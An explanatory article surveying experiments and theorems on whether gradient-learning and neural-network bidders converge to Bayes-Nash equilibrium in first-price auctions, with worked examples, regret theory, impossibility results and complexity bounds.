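# Do learning algorithms find auction equilibria? Experiments, negative theorems and explanations

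## The auction, the equilibrium and the learning bidder

In a sealed-bid auction each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. In the simplest of these auctions, economists know that perfectly rational bidders would play a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, a set of bidding rules from which no bidder can gain on average by changing its own. Since 2021 researchers have run many simulations in which the bidders are not given this theory. Each bidder changes its bids a little at a time in the direction that raises its own payoff, and the bidders end up very close to the equilibrium. Neural networks that bid against copies of themselves did so across a wide range of auctions. According to *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023), the method also works when the bidders differ, and in two-sided markets, which have infinitely many equilibria.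 General theorems about learning gave no reason to expect this. In other games similar learning rules cycle or become chaotic, and in some auctions an exact equilibrium is intractable to compute. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) describes an "apparent contradiction" between the theory and the experiments.

Similar software already bids for real money. Ahunbay and colleagues note that online advertising markets have moved from second-price to first-price auctions, and buyers there routinely leave the bidding to programs that adjust to past results. The bids these programs settle on affect how much the sellers earn and who gets the ad slots.

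### Two auction formats and one equilibrium

The textbook model has one item and n bidders. Each bidder knows only its own value for the item, which is the most it would pay. The bidders draw their values independently from a probability distribution, the prior, which they all know. A bidder with value v who wins and pays p has a payoff of v − p, and a loser's payoff is zero. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction the winner pays the highest losing bid.

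In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can do no better than bid its value, whatever its rivals do. A higher bid only adds wins at prices above the value, and a lower bid only gives up wins at prices below it. The format also has odd equilibria. For example, if one bidder always bids the highest possible value and everyone else bids zero, nobody gains by changing. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, who started the neural experiments with *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, regard such equilibria as often unnatural and look for symmetric ones.

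In a first-price auction, bidding one's value earns nothing even after a win. The bidder has to bid less, and each reduction raises the profit from winning while lowering the chance of it. How far to go depends on how far the rivals go. A strategy is therefore a bid function β, a rule that gives a bid for every value the bidder might have. A set of bid functions β* is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, for every bidder i and every alternative bid function,

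$$U_i(\beta_i^*, \beta_{-i}^*) \ \ge\ U_i(\beta_i, \beta_{-i}^*),$$

where U is the average payoff over all draws of the values and −i stands for everyone except bidder i.

With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, a few lines of algebra give the equilibrium. Suppose the rival uses an increasing bid function α. A bid b wins whenever the rival's value is below α⁻¹(b), the value at which the rival would itself bid b. Since values are uniform, the probability of winning is that same number, and the expected payoff is (v − b)·α⁻¹(b). Now let a bidder who currently bids α(v) raise its bid slightly. It pays more in every auction it wins, which costs v per unit of extra bid, because v is its chance of winning. It also beats a few more rivals, those with values just above v. There are 1/α′(v) of them per unit of extra bid, and beating each is worth v − α(v). The net effect is

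$$-v + \frac{v-\alpha(v)}{\alpha'(v)}.$$

At a symmetric equilibrium this is zero for every v, so vα′(v) + α(v) = v. The left side is the derivative of v·α(v), so v·α(v) = v²/2 and α(v) = v/2, meaning each bidder bids half its value. To check this, suppose a rival bids half its value. A bid b of up to 1/2 then wins with probability 2b and earns 2b(v − b) on average, which is largest at b = v/2. A bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4, wins 80% of the time and earns 0.32 on average.

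With n bidders and uniform values, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times the value, as William Vickrey showed in 1961. For other priors, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, give the bid as the expected highest value among the rivals, conditional on all their values being below the bidder's own. When bidders draw from different priors, the equilibrium conditions become a system of non-linear differential equations that generally has no closed-form solution, as Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*. This difficulty motivates interest in programs that might learn the equilibrium.

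### A bidder that learns one number

Take the same two bidders, and let each bid a fixed fraction of its value and adjust only that fraction, its slope. If a bidder's slope a is no larger than the rival's slope c, it wins with probability av/c and earns (1 − a)v when it does. The average of v² is 1/3, so the average payoff is a(1 − a)/(3c). The bidder's gradient is the derivative of this payoff in its own a, with the rival held fixed: (1 − 2a)/(3c). When both bidders have the same slope, it becomes

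$$\frac{1-2a}{3a}.$$

(The payoff formula is different for a above c, but its derivative at a = c is the same.) The gradient is positive below one half, negative above it, and zero only at one half, the equilibrium slope. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of the gradient to the slope in each round. The numbers below use a multiple of 0.3.

| Round | Slope from 0.8 | Gradient | Slope from 0.3 | Gradient |
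|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | −0.250 | 0.300 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.725 | −0.207 | 0.433 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.663 | −0.164 | 0.464 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.614 | −0.124 | 0.480 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.577 | −0.089 | 0.488 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.550 | −0.061 | 0.493 | 0.010 |

After ten rounds, the bidders who began at 0.8 have reached 0.505. Once they are close to one half, each round removes about 40% of their remaining distance from it.

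When both bidders use slope a, each wins half the auctions and earns (1 − a)/3 on average, which is 0.233 at a slope of 0.3 and only 0.167 at the equilibrium. Bidders who start with low slopes therefore earn less as they learn. Each step would raise a bidder's own payoff if the rival's slope stayed fixed, but the rival is learning too. If they instead adjusted their slopes to raise their joint payoff, they would end up bidding zero. Ordinary optimization theory assumes a single learner improving a fixed objective, so it does not settle what happens here.

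The one-number example carries over to a model in which the bid at every value moves separately. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026) study this model in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, with each bid following the expression −v + (v − α)/α′ from the derivation above. For a straight line α = av, that expression equals v(1 − 2a)/a. It is proportional to v, so the line stays straight and only its slope changes, towards one half. The slope also converges to one half if both bidders start by bidding zero at every value. The gradient is undefined there because the bid function is flat, but with a rule for flat stretches, the slope rises at once and its distance from one half shrinks at least as fast as e⁻⁴ᵗ in learning time t.

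### Utility loss

For most auctions nobody knows the equilibrium, so experimenters usually measure utility loss, which is how much a bidder could still gain by switching to its best response. They often express it as a share of the bidder's payoff. The bidders are in equilibrium when every bidder's loss is zero, and in an ε-equilibrium when no bidder's loss exceeds ε.

A bidder can lose little even when its bids are well off the equilibrium. Suppose the rival bids half its value and the bidder bids a times its own value, with a at most one half. The bidder's average payoff is 2a(1 − a)/3, which is 1/6 at the equilibrium, a = 1/2. At a = 0.45 the payoff is 0.165, a loss of 1%, although every bid is 10% too low. The loss is small because the payoff curve is flat near its top. In general the proportional loss is (1 − 2a)², the square of the proportional error in the bids, so a loss of 0.1% is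 possible with bids that are 3% too low. Bids that are 10% too high lose more, 2.2%, partly because a bidder with a value above 0.91 then bids more than 0.5, the most its rival ever bids.

Experimental economists met the same problem with human subjects. Laboratory bids differed from the equilibrium prediction, and several studies took this as evidence against the theory. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, replied that it is more natural to measure subjects' errors in expected payoff, and that on this measure the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models. Other experimenters disputed his premise and went on testing bids. Either measure can be right for learning algorithms, since errors in bids matter to a seller who wants to predict prices and lost payoff matters to a bidder deciding whether to switch strategy.

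In the neural experiments too, a small loss did not always mean that bids were close to equilibrium. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues trained four bidders in an auction of four identical units with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, a rule that extends the second-price idea to several items and makes truthful bidding an equilibrium. The loss was only 0.6%, but the bids differed from truthful ones by 0.143 (the root of the mean squared difference) on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. The bidders never won all four units during training, so their bid for the last unit had no consequences and they never learned what to bid for it. Bichler and colleagues therefore report the distance between bid functions as well as the loss where the equilibrium is known.

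### Regret and the equilibrium sets

Much of the theory of learning in games starts from a weaker idea than equilibrium. External regret is the payoff a learner missed by not playing the best single fixed action throughout:

$$R_T = \max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u(a', a_{-i}^t) - u(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t) \right].$$

Suppose a bidder values an item at 80 cents, bids 60, 40 and 40 cents in three rounds, and faces rival bids of 30, 50 and 20. It wins the first and third rounds and earns 20 + 40 = 60 cents. A constant bid of 35 would have won the same two rounds and earned 90, and no other constant bid in multiples of five cents would have earned more. The regret is the difference, 30 cents, or 10 per round. This calculation holds the rivals' bids fixed, though rivals who also learn might have responded differently to a constant 35.

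A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average external regret goes to zero whatever the other bidders do. Gradient ascent on the probabilities of a finite set of bids has this property if its steps shrink at a suitable rate, for instance in proportion to 1/√t. When all the bidders use no-regret algorithms, the property also restricts their joint behavior, and stating that restriction requires two relaxations of Nash equilibrium.

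In a Nash equilibrium, every player randomizes independently, and none can gain by changing strategy. In a correlated equilibrium, players may follow signals from a common source, as drivers follow a traffic light, and no player gains by disobeying its signal after seeing it. In an example from the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* lecture notes (2020), the source picks one pair of opposite actions with probability 1/3 and the reverse pair with probability 2/3. Two players who randomized independently could not reproduce this, because they would sometimes choose the same action. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must decide before seeing its signal whether to follow it or commit to one fixed action, and no player gains by committing. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. Bürgermeister and colleagues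 define versions for bidders who know their own values, and the same nesting holds.

Farina (2023), in *Learning in games*, gives the standard result that if all players' external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average joint play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This follows because average regret is what a player would have gained per round by always playing its best fixed action, and in a coarse correlated equilibrium no player can gain this way. Reaching the smaller set of correlated equilibria takes a stronger property, no internal regret, under which a player also cannot gain by replacing every use of one action with another. Ahunbay and colleagues describe the algorithms that guarantee this as often too intricate.

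A first-price auction shows how weak coarse correlated equilibrium can be. Two bidders both value the item at 1 and both know it. In Nash equilibrium they bid 1 and earn nothing. Suppose instead that a common source draws a number x and both bid x, with a coin flip deciding who gets the item. The source picks x = 0 with probability 1/e, about 0.37, and otherwise spreads x between 0 and 0.63 so that the chance of x falling below b is 0.37/(1 − b). The average price is then 0.26, and each bidder earns 0.37 on average. A bidder who ignores x and always bids b wins whenever x is below b, and so earns (1 − b) · 0.37/(1 − b), which is also 0.37. Ignoring x gains nothing, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, at about a quarter of the competitive price. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a bidder who has seen x would bid slightly more and win every time. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner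 (2022) point out in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* that coarse correlated equilibria can even include actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The absence of regret alone therefore does not explain why simulated bidders end up at v/2.

### What it means to reach equilibrium

Researchers use "converges to equilibrium" to mean several different things. In last-iterate convergence, the current strategies approach the equilibrium, as the slopes in the table do. In time-average convergence, only the average of play over all rounds approaches it. A bidder that alternated between slopes of 0.4 and 0.6 would bid v/2 on average but not in any single round. The textbook example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Gradient learners in this game circle around the fifty-fifty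 equilibrium while their averages converge to it.

Farina's theorem concerns averages, but if the strategies themselves settle, they form an equilibrium, because a learner with vanishing regret against rivals who have stopped changing must be playing a best response to them. Bichler and colleagues use this fact for auctions with a finite grid of values and bids, where a run that converges has therefore found an equilibrium. Regret theory does not establish whether a run will converge.

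One measure of the distance between bid functions can rise while another falls, so the choice of measure needs the same care. Bichler and colleagues give an example in their paper on pricing games, which translates to an ordinary selling auction as follows. Both bidders bid 0.8 of their value up to a value of 0.5, and above that their bids rise by only 0.2 per unit of value. A bidder with value 0.5 bids 0.40, where the equilibrium bid is 0.25, and a bidder with value 1 bids exactly the equilibrium 0.50. For every value in between, the bid is too high, but the gradient pushes it higher because the bid function is so flat there that a slightly larger bid beats many more rival values. At that moment the mean squared distance to equilibrium is growing. The largest error at any single value shrinks throughout, and their convergence proof tracks this error. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues had earlier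 plotted learning paths in a simpler setting, where the bid function consists of two straight pieces. Some paths moved away from the equilibrium for a while, but all of them ended there.

The remaining distinction is between symmetric self-play and independent learning. In symmetric self-play all bidders share one strategy and receive the same update. The table is in effect an example, since two slopes that start equal and follow the same rule stay equal. This restriction makes the problem much simpler, because only one bid function has to be updated instead of n. In independent learning each bidder keeps and updates its own strategy. If one of two bidders starts at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, with the same multiple of 0.3, the slopes become 0.661 and 0.350 after one round, 0.539 and 0.395 after two, and 0.462 and 0.434 after three. The bidder who started high drops below one half because its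 rival bids so little. After four rounds the slopes are 0.459 and 0.463, and from there they rise towards one half almost together.

When each bidder's strategy is a single number, independent learners also find the equilibrium from this starting point. Learning whole bid functions is harder because each bidder's gradient depends on the shape of the other's function. In first-price auctions with symmetric bidders, the symmetric equilibrium is the only one, so assuming a shared strategy excludes no equilibria. The assumption does restrict the learning path, because different starting points, learning rates or random errors would make two bidders' strategies differ. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener leave open whether their convergence result still holds in that case.

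## General theorems that give reason to expect failure

Bidders who follow their gradients settle at the equilibrium of the first-price auction with uniform values. The same update rule never settles in many other games, and general theorems make its success in auctions look surprising. Some of these theorems show that learning can cycle or become chaotic, and others show that there is a single game in which every learning rule of a broad type fails. Other work measures how long it takes to compute an equilibrium or gives examples of how little the no-regret property guarantees. Most of the theorems are not about auctions, and the rest rely on auctions with special features, so it matters which games each theorem covers.

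### Cycles and chaos

In matching pennies, player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if the two coins match and pays one unit if they differ. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and player 2's is the negative of that. Player 1's gradient is therefore 4(q − ½), and player 2's is −4(p − ½). The only equilibrium is p = q = ½. In the table, the players start at p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, and each adds 0.05 times their own gradient to their probability in each round.

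| Round | p | q | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.460 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.420 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.676 | 0.382 | 0.212 |
| 8 | 0.498 | 0.266 | 0.234 |
| 16 | 0.226 | 0.505 | 0.274 |
| 24 | 0.508 | 0.820 | 0.320 |
| 32 | 0.874 | 0.487 | 0.375 |

Player 1 starts by playing heads too often, so player 2 moves towards tails. Once q is below one half, player 1 also does better with tails and lowers p. When p falls below one half, player 2 turns back towards heads. After 32 rounds the players have circled the equilibrium once and are almost twice as far from it as when they began. Smaller steps slow this outward drift, and with infinitely small steps the players would circle at a constant distance forever. Over the 32 rounds p averages 0.502 and q averages 0.527, so the averages are close to the equilibrium even though the current strategies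 never approach it.

Player 1's gradient depends only on q, so nothing in player 1's own payoff corrects p when it is too high. In the auction, a bidder's gradient also depends on its own slope. When that slope, a, is below the rival's slope c, the gradient is (1 − 2a)/(3c), which is positive until a reaches one half, for any such c.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier proofs that no-regret learners can spiral outwards, return periodically to where they started, or move chaotically, so that tiny differences in the starting point make play unpredictable. Some of these proofs concern zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and equilibria are easy to compute. Time averages can converge in all these cases, which is why regret theory does not predict this behaviour. Sanders and colleagues (2018) ran learning rules on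 games with randomly drawn payoffs and concluded that chaos is typical in large games.

Stronger results exist for multiplicative weights, a no-regret algorithm that raises the probability of each action exponentially in its payoff. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, report that it can approximate arbitrary dynamical systems in suitably chosen games. For its continuous-time version, the replicator dynamics, determining whether play will ever enter a given region of strategies is Turing-complete, meaning that in general it is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop.

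These results apply to some games, but they do not establish that standard auctions are among them. Games with random payoffs are a poor model of an auction, where every bidder's payoff comes from the same formula, (v − b) times the chance of winning. One negative result covers nearly all finite games. Under a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights and a version of gradient ascent, an equilibrium in which some player randomizes is almost never stable. This result does not apply to the first-price auction with a continuous range of values, because a bidder's value determines its bid and the equilibrium involves no randomizing. On a finite grid, however, every equilibrium of an auction may involve randomizing.

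The theorems that guarantee convergence do not cover the auction either. They usually assume that the game has a potential function, a single quantity that rises whenever any player improves its own payoff, or that the gradients satisfy a condition called monotonicity. Bichler and colleagues proved that the first-price auction satisfies neither monotonicity nor the weaker Minty condition. Fictitious play, in which each bidder best-responds to the past frequencies of its rivals' bids, cycles in at least one small auction.

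### Games that defeat every learning rule

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no learning rule in a very large class, the uncoupled dynamics, converges to Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games that have only one equilibrium. A dynamic is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Gradient ascent, best-response dynamics, fictitious play and the replicator dynamics are all uncoupled. The theorem concerns smooth, deterministic dynamics in continuous time, and it requires the equilibrium to be stable against small disturbances.

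One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that one way of differing from player 1 has a higher payoff than the other. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 must then mix slightly unevenly, for example with probability 0.52, while players 2 and 3 stay at one half. A dynamic that converges in this new game must stand still at (0.52, ½, ½). An uncoupled rule uses only a player's own payoffs, and player 1's are the same in both games, so player 1 must also stand still at (0.52, ½, ½) in the original game. The same holds for every other probability near one half. Player 1 therefore never corrects its error while the others are at one half, and by symmetry neither does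 player 2 or player 3.

An equilibrium like this one cannot be stable. Near it, the motion depends on a matrix that records how each player's speed responds to each player's position, and small errors die out only if every eigenvalue of that matrix has a negative real part. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which record how each player responds to its own errors. Here those entries are all zero, as they are in matching pennies, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts.

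The proof depends on being able to change player 3's payoffs without changing player 1's. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled dynamics do converge in some special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. A symmetric first-price auction is similar, because all bidders have the same payoff formula and draw their values from the same prior, so a bidder's own payoff function determines those of its rivals. Symmetric self-play makes this link explicit by giving all bidders the same update. The theorem therefore shows that no uncoupled rule converges in every game, but it leaves open whether gradient ascent converges in this auction.

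Learning rules that use randomness and memory can also get around the theorem. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), a sequel, studies players who can choose at random and remember the last two rounds. If everyone has just repeated the same actions and a player's action is a best reply, the player repeats it again; otherwise the player picks an action at random. If a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, this rule finds one with probability one and stays there. With memory of only the latest round, no uncoupled rule can guarantee this, even with random choices. The search is very slow, however: with three players, ten actions each and a single equilibrium, the players must hit a one-in-a-thousand combination twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. The bidders in the auction experiments instead follow their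 gradients in small steps from wherever they start.

Milionis and colleagues drop the requirement that the dynamic be uncoupled. Their dynamics may use every player's payoffs, as long as the next strategies depend continuously on the current ones, without randomness or memory of earlier rounds. They still find a game in which every such dynamic has starting points that do not end up at equilibrium. The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop inside the space of all strategies, which is a solid body without holes. A dynamic that carried every starting point to the loop would shrink the whole body continuously onto a ring, which is impossible, just as a drum's skin cannot be pulled onto its rim without tearing. Some strategies must therefore stay away from the loop, at a rest point or on a separate cycle.

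The loop is a numerical coincidence, and an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs typically breaks it into a few isolated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that games without such coincidences do have a suitable dynamic, which moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium from everywhere. For approximate equilibria, the theorem does not depend on a coincidence. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the dynamic has to settle on exactly the set of strategies from which no one can gain more than ε, the theorem holds for ε up to about 0.09. For suitable ε, it also covers a region of games around the original one.

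In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) clarify the theorem's scope. They explain that it uses the most demanding definition of convergence, under which every equilibrium on the loop must be a rest point and all of them must be equally attractive. Under a weaker definition, a dynamic can take every starting point to some equilibrium, even in the loop game. An experimenter who trains bidders needs only this weaker outcome. The symmetric equilibrium of the standard first-price auction is also a single point, so the difficulty caused by the loop does not arise there.

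The rule "move straight to the equilibrium" is useless to anyone who does not already know the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues prove that if a given line contains an equilibrium, one can find it quickly. A single step of the straight-line rule gives such a line, so computing the step must be as hard as computing the equilibrium. They conjecture more generally that if some rule with easily computable steps converged in every game, even after exponentially many steps, there would be an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria. They prove this for two families of rules and show that standard proof techniques are unlikely to settle the general case. Gradient ascent has easily computable steps but fails to converge even in matching pennies, so its success in auctions is consistent with the conjecture.

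### The time it takes to compute an equilibrium

If some learning rule reached equilibrium quickly in every game, one could compute equilibria quickly by simulating it. Evidence that no efficient algorithm exists for computing equilibria, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, is therefore also evidence against such a rule. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because a certain path must end somewhere, although the path may be exponentially long. Daskalakis and colleagues (2009) proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

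Auctions of many items at once can be harder than that. In *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*, Cai and Papadimitriou (2014) prove that finding an equilibrium is PP-hard when a seller runs a separate second-price auction for each item at the same time. PP is the class of yes-or-no problems that amount to asking whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some property, such as whether most assignments of true and false to a logical formula's variables make it true.

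Their proof turns that question into an auction. For each variable in the formula, there is an item and a rival bidder who wants only that item and values it high or low with equal probability. These rivals bid almost exactly their values. Another bidder, whose values for bundles encode the formula, does best to win exactly the items whose rivals drew low values. This bidder therefore wins a random set of items, which corresponds to a random assignment of true and false to the variables. One last item is worth less to this bidder whenever the assignment satisfies the formula. The rival's bid for that item is set so that the bidder wants to win it only if fewer than half of all assignments satisfy the formula. Finding out who wins the last item in equilibrium therefore answers the question.

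Even when every rival's strategy is fixed, finding or checking a bidder's best response is PP-hard. Cai and Papadimitriou take this as a bad sign for no-regret learning in such auctions. Allowing a small constant error helps only somewhat, because finding or recognizing an approximate equilibrium is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. These results apply only when the number of items is large. With three variables there are only eight assignments, which a computer can check one by one.

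For a single item, the hardness of computing an equilibrium depends on what the bidders believe about each other. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studies auctions with continuous values and a finite list of bids. It allows subjective priors, meaning that two bidders may hold different beliefs about the values of a third. In this setting, computing an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even for some constant error. The proof needs many bidders. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for cases where the numbers of bidders and bids are fixed and the priors are reasonably simple.

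Subjective priors make such proofs easier because a bidder may believe that nearly all its rivals have value zero. The designer of a hard example can then choose which bidders respond to which others and connect them like the parts of a circuit. Under the standard common prior, all bidders face almost the same competition. Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, proved the first hardness result for common priors by making the tie-breaking rule asymmetric. When two or three bidders tie for the highest bid, the auctioneer may give particular bidders a better chance of winning. Under such a rule, computing an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with only three possible bids.

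The hard examples are unusual auctions. Every ordinary bidder has a value near zero with probability close to one, so serious competition is rare. The remaining problem is to compute the value at which each bidder switches from the middle bid to the highest one. An extra bidder, who bids zero or the maximum with equal probability, makes ties work as the construction requires.

Chen and Peng found an approximation scheme for the usual rule, which picks a winner at random among those who tie. For any fixed error ε, its running time grows only with the fourth power of the number of bidders, although it may rise steeply as ε shrinks. The tie rule is only part of the difference between this result and the hardness proof. The proof concerns errors that shrink as the number of bidders grows, while the algorithm is efficient for errors that stay fixed.

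*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for the standard symmetric auction, in which bidders draw their values independently from the same continuous distribution. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and Giannakopoulos, 2024) covers the setting closest to many simulations, where values and bids both come from a grid. It gives an efficient algorithm for approximate symmetric equilibria when priors are identical and independent. If the bidders' beliefs are subjective, however, it proves that deciding whether an equilibrium without randomized bids exists is NP-complete, and that computing a randomized one is PPAD-complete. New work on correlated priors, where a bidder's value carries information about its rivals' values,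 was still appearing in October 2026, including *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2026).

All the hardness results are about the worst case. They make it unlikely that any algorithm is fast on every auction in a family, and a few contrived auctions are enough to prove that. An algorithm may still be fast on every auction that an economist would think of simulating. Ahunbay and colleagues take a hardness result for one type of auction as a sign that gradient learners there will converge slowly or never. That inference is reasonable for auctions with hundreds of bidders, elaborate beliefs or many interacting items, but much weaker for two to ten bidders with a common prior. Fast convergence in a small auction is not evidence against the theorems, which concern how the running time grows. An equilibrium that is easy to compute does not guarantee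 convergence either, since gradient ascent circles in matching pennies, which is trivial to solve. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* treats complexity and convergence as separate questions.

### Outcomes that no-regret learning permits

Regret theory promises only that average play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria, and these can lie very far from Nash equilibrium. The earlier example of two bidders with value 1 who always submit the same random bid x comes from Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*. The exact distribution of x is

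$$P(x \le b) = \frac{1/e}{1-b} \qquad \text{for } 0 \le b \le 1-\tfrac{1}{e},$$

and each bidder wins half the time at every price.

To find the average price, integrate the probability that x exceeds b over all b from 0 to 1 − 1/e:

$$\int_0^{1-1/e}\left(1-\frac{1/e}{1-b}\right)db = \left(1-\frac1e\right)-\frac1e = 1-\frac2e \approx 0.26.$$

The item is worth 1 to whoever wins it, so the bidders share the remaining 2/e, and each earns 1/e on average. Any constant bid up to 1 − 1/e earns the same amount, and a higher bid always wins but earns less. Over 1,000 rounds, a constant bid of 0.3 would win about 526 auctions at a profit of 0.7 each, and a constant bid of 0.5 would win about 736 at a profit of 0.5 each. Both earn about 368 in total, the same as following the copied bids. Neither bidder has any regret, although the price in Nash equilibrium is 1.

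The distribution makes low prices as frequent as they can be without giving a bidder a reason to commit to a fixed bid. Feldman and colleagues prove that this is the worst case. In every coarse correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction, whatever the bidders' values, the average price is at least 1 − 2/e of the second-highest value. With n bidders who have the same value, the bound is 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹, which is 59% for three bidders, 91% for five and 99.9% for ten. The bound rises with n because each bidder's share of the profit from low prices shrinks as the group grows, while a bidder who commits to a fixed bid still keeps the whole profit whenever it wins.

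When values differ, the item can also go to a bidder who doesn't value it most. Feldman and colleagues describe a coarse correlated equilibrium in which Alice, whose value is 1, wins 4% of the auctions against Bob, whose value is 2. If no one bids above their own value, the winner's average value in any coarse correlated equilibrium is at least 81% of the highest value. Without that restriction, the bound falls to 63%.

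Correlated equilibrium removes all of these outcomes. If the winning bid were sometimes below the second-highest value, at least one of the two bidders with the highest values would win no more than half of the auctions at the lowest winning bids that occur. When that bidder received a signal to bid so low, it could bid slightly more and win all of these auctions at almost the same price. The no-regret property doesn't remove these outcomes because external regret doesn't account for deviations that depend on the signal.

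Bidding programs could be designed to reach the copied-bid outcome. Two programs could share a long list of bids drawn from the distribution above, with each following the list until its rival departs from it, then switching permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Against each other they stay on the list, where no fixed bid would have done noticeably better. Against any other opponent, the ordinary algorithm takes over. Both programs are therefore no-regret algorithms, yet when they play each other the seller receives about a quarter of the competitive price. Gradient ascent has no shared list, but it has the same regret guarantee. That guarantee does not even ensure that a bidder stops making bids that are strictly worse than another bid whatever the rivals do. Ahunbay and colleagues note that in some games gradient ascent keeps playing such actions a positive fraction of the time.

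## Neural networks that learn to bid by playing themselves

Bichler and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich replaced the single slope of the earlier example with a neural network. The network takes a bidder's value and returns a bid, so its weights determine a whole bid function. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of ten nodes each, or 141 adjustable numbers when there is one value and one bid. The bidders play many simulated auctions, move their weights a small step in the direction that raises their own average payoff, and repeat. Symmetric bidders share one network. The method is called Neural Pseudogradient Ascent (NPGA) because of the unusual way it computes that direction.

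### Why the usual gradient drives bids to zero

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how the result changes with every weight for each training example, then averages over the examples. In an auction this average is badly wrong. Suppose the bidder's value is 0.8 and the highest rival bid is 0.4. Any bid below 0.4 earns nothing, so the derivative there is zero. A bid above 0.4 wins and earns 0.8 minus the bid, so the derivative is −1. The payoff jumps by 0.4 at the rival's bid, but neither derivative reflects the jump, so the network gets no signal from losing and a signal to bid less from every win.

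Averaging over many auctions does not fix this. In the uniform example, a bid b wins with probability 2b against a rival who bids half its value. The average payoff is therefore 2b(v − b), and its derivative, 2v − 4b, is zero at the equilibrium bid v/2. Backpropagation averages −1 over the auctions won and 0 over those lost, which gives −2b, a negative number for every positive bid. The missing part, 2(v − b), comes from the profit on lost auctions that a slightly higher bid would win.

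In a companion paper, *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) tried backpropagation on single-item auctions anyway. It failed every time, and all players ended up bidding zero whatever their value.

### Perturbing the weights

NPGA uses evolution strategies, an older technique that changes the weights at random and observes what happens to the payoff. For each network, one iteration goes as follows:

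1. Draw values for all bidders in a batch of 131,072 auctions (2¹⁷), and compute the bidder's average payoff with its current weights.
2. Make 64 copies of the network and add small random numbers, ε, to the weights of each copy. The random numbers have mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Let each copy bid in the same auctions against the rivals' current, unperturbed networks. Its score φ is its average payoff minus the payoff from step 1.
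4. Weight each copy's random numbers by its score and average them:

$$\frac{1}{64\,\sigma^2}\sum_{p=1}^{64}\varphi_p\,\varepsilon_p.$$

5. Move the weights a small step in this direction.

Copies that did better than the original pull the weights towards their own random changes, and copies that did worse push them away.

The one-number auction shows that this works. If both bidders bid 0.8 of their value, each earns 0.0667 on average. Against a rival who stays at 0.8, a copy with slope 0.7 earns 0.0875 and one with slope 0.9 earns 0.0368, so their scores are +0.0208 and −0.0298. With σ = 0.1 and two copies instead of 64, the formula gives a gradient of −0.253, close to the exact value of −0.250 from the table in the first section.

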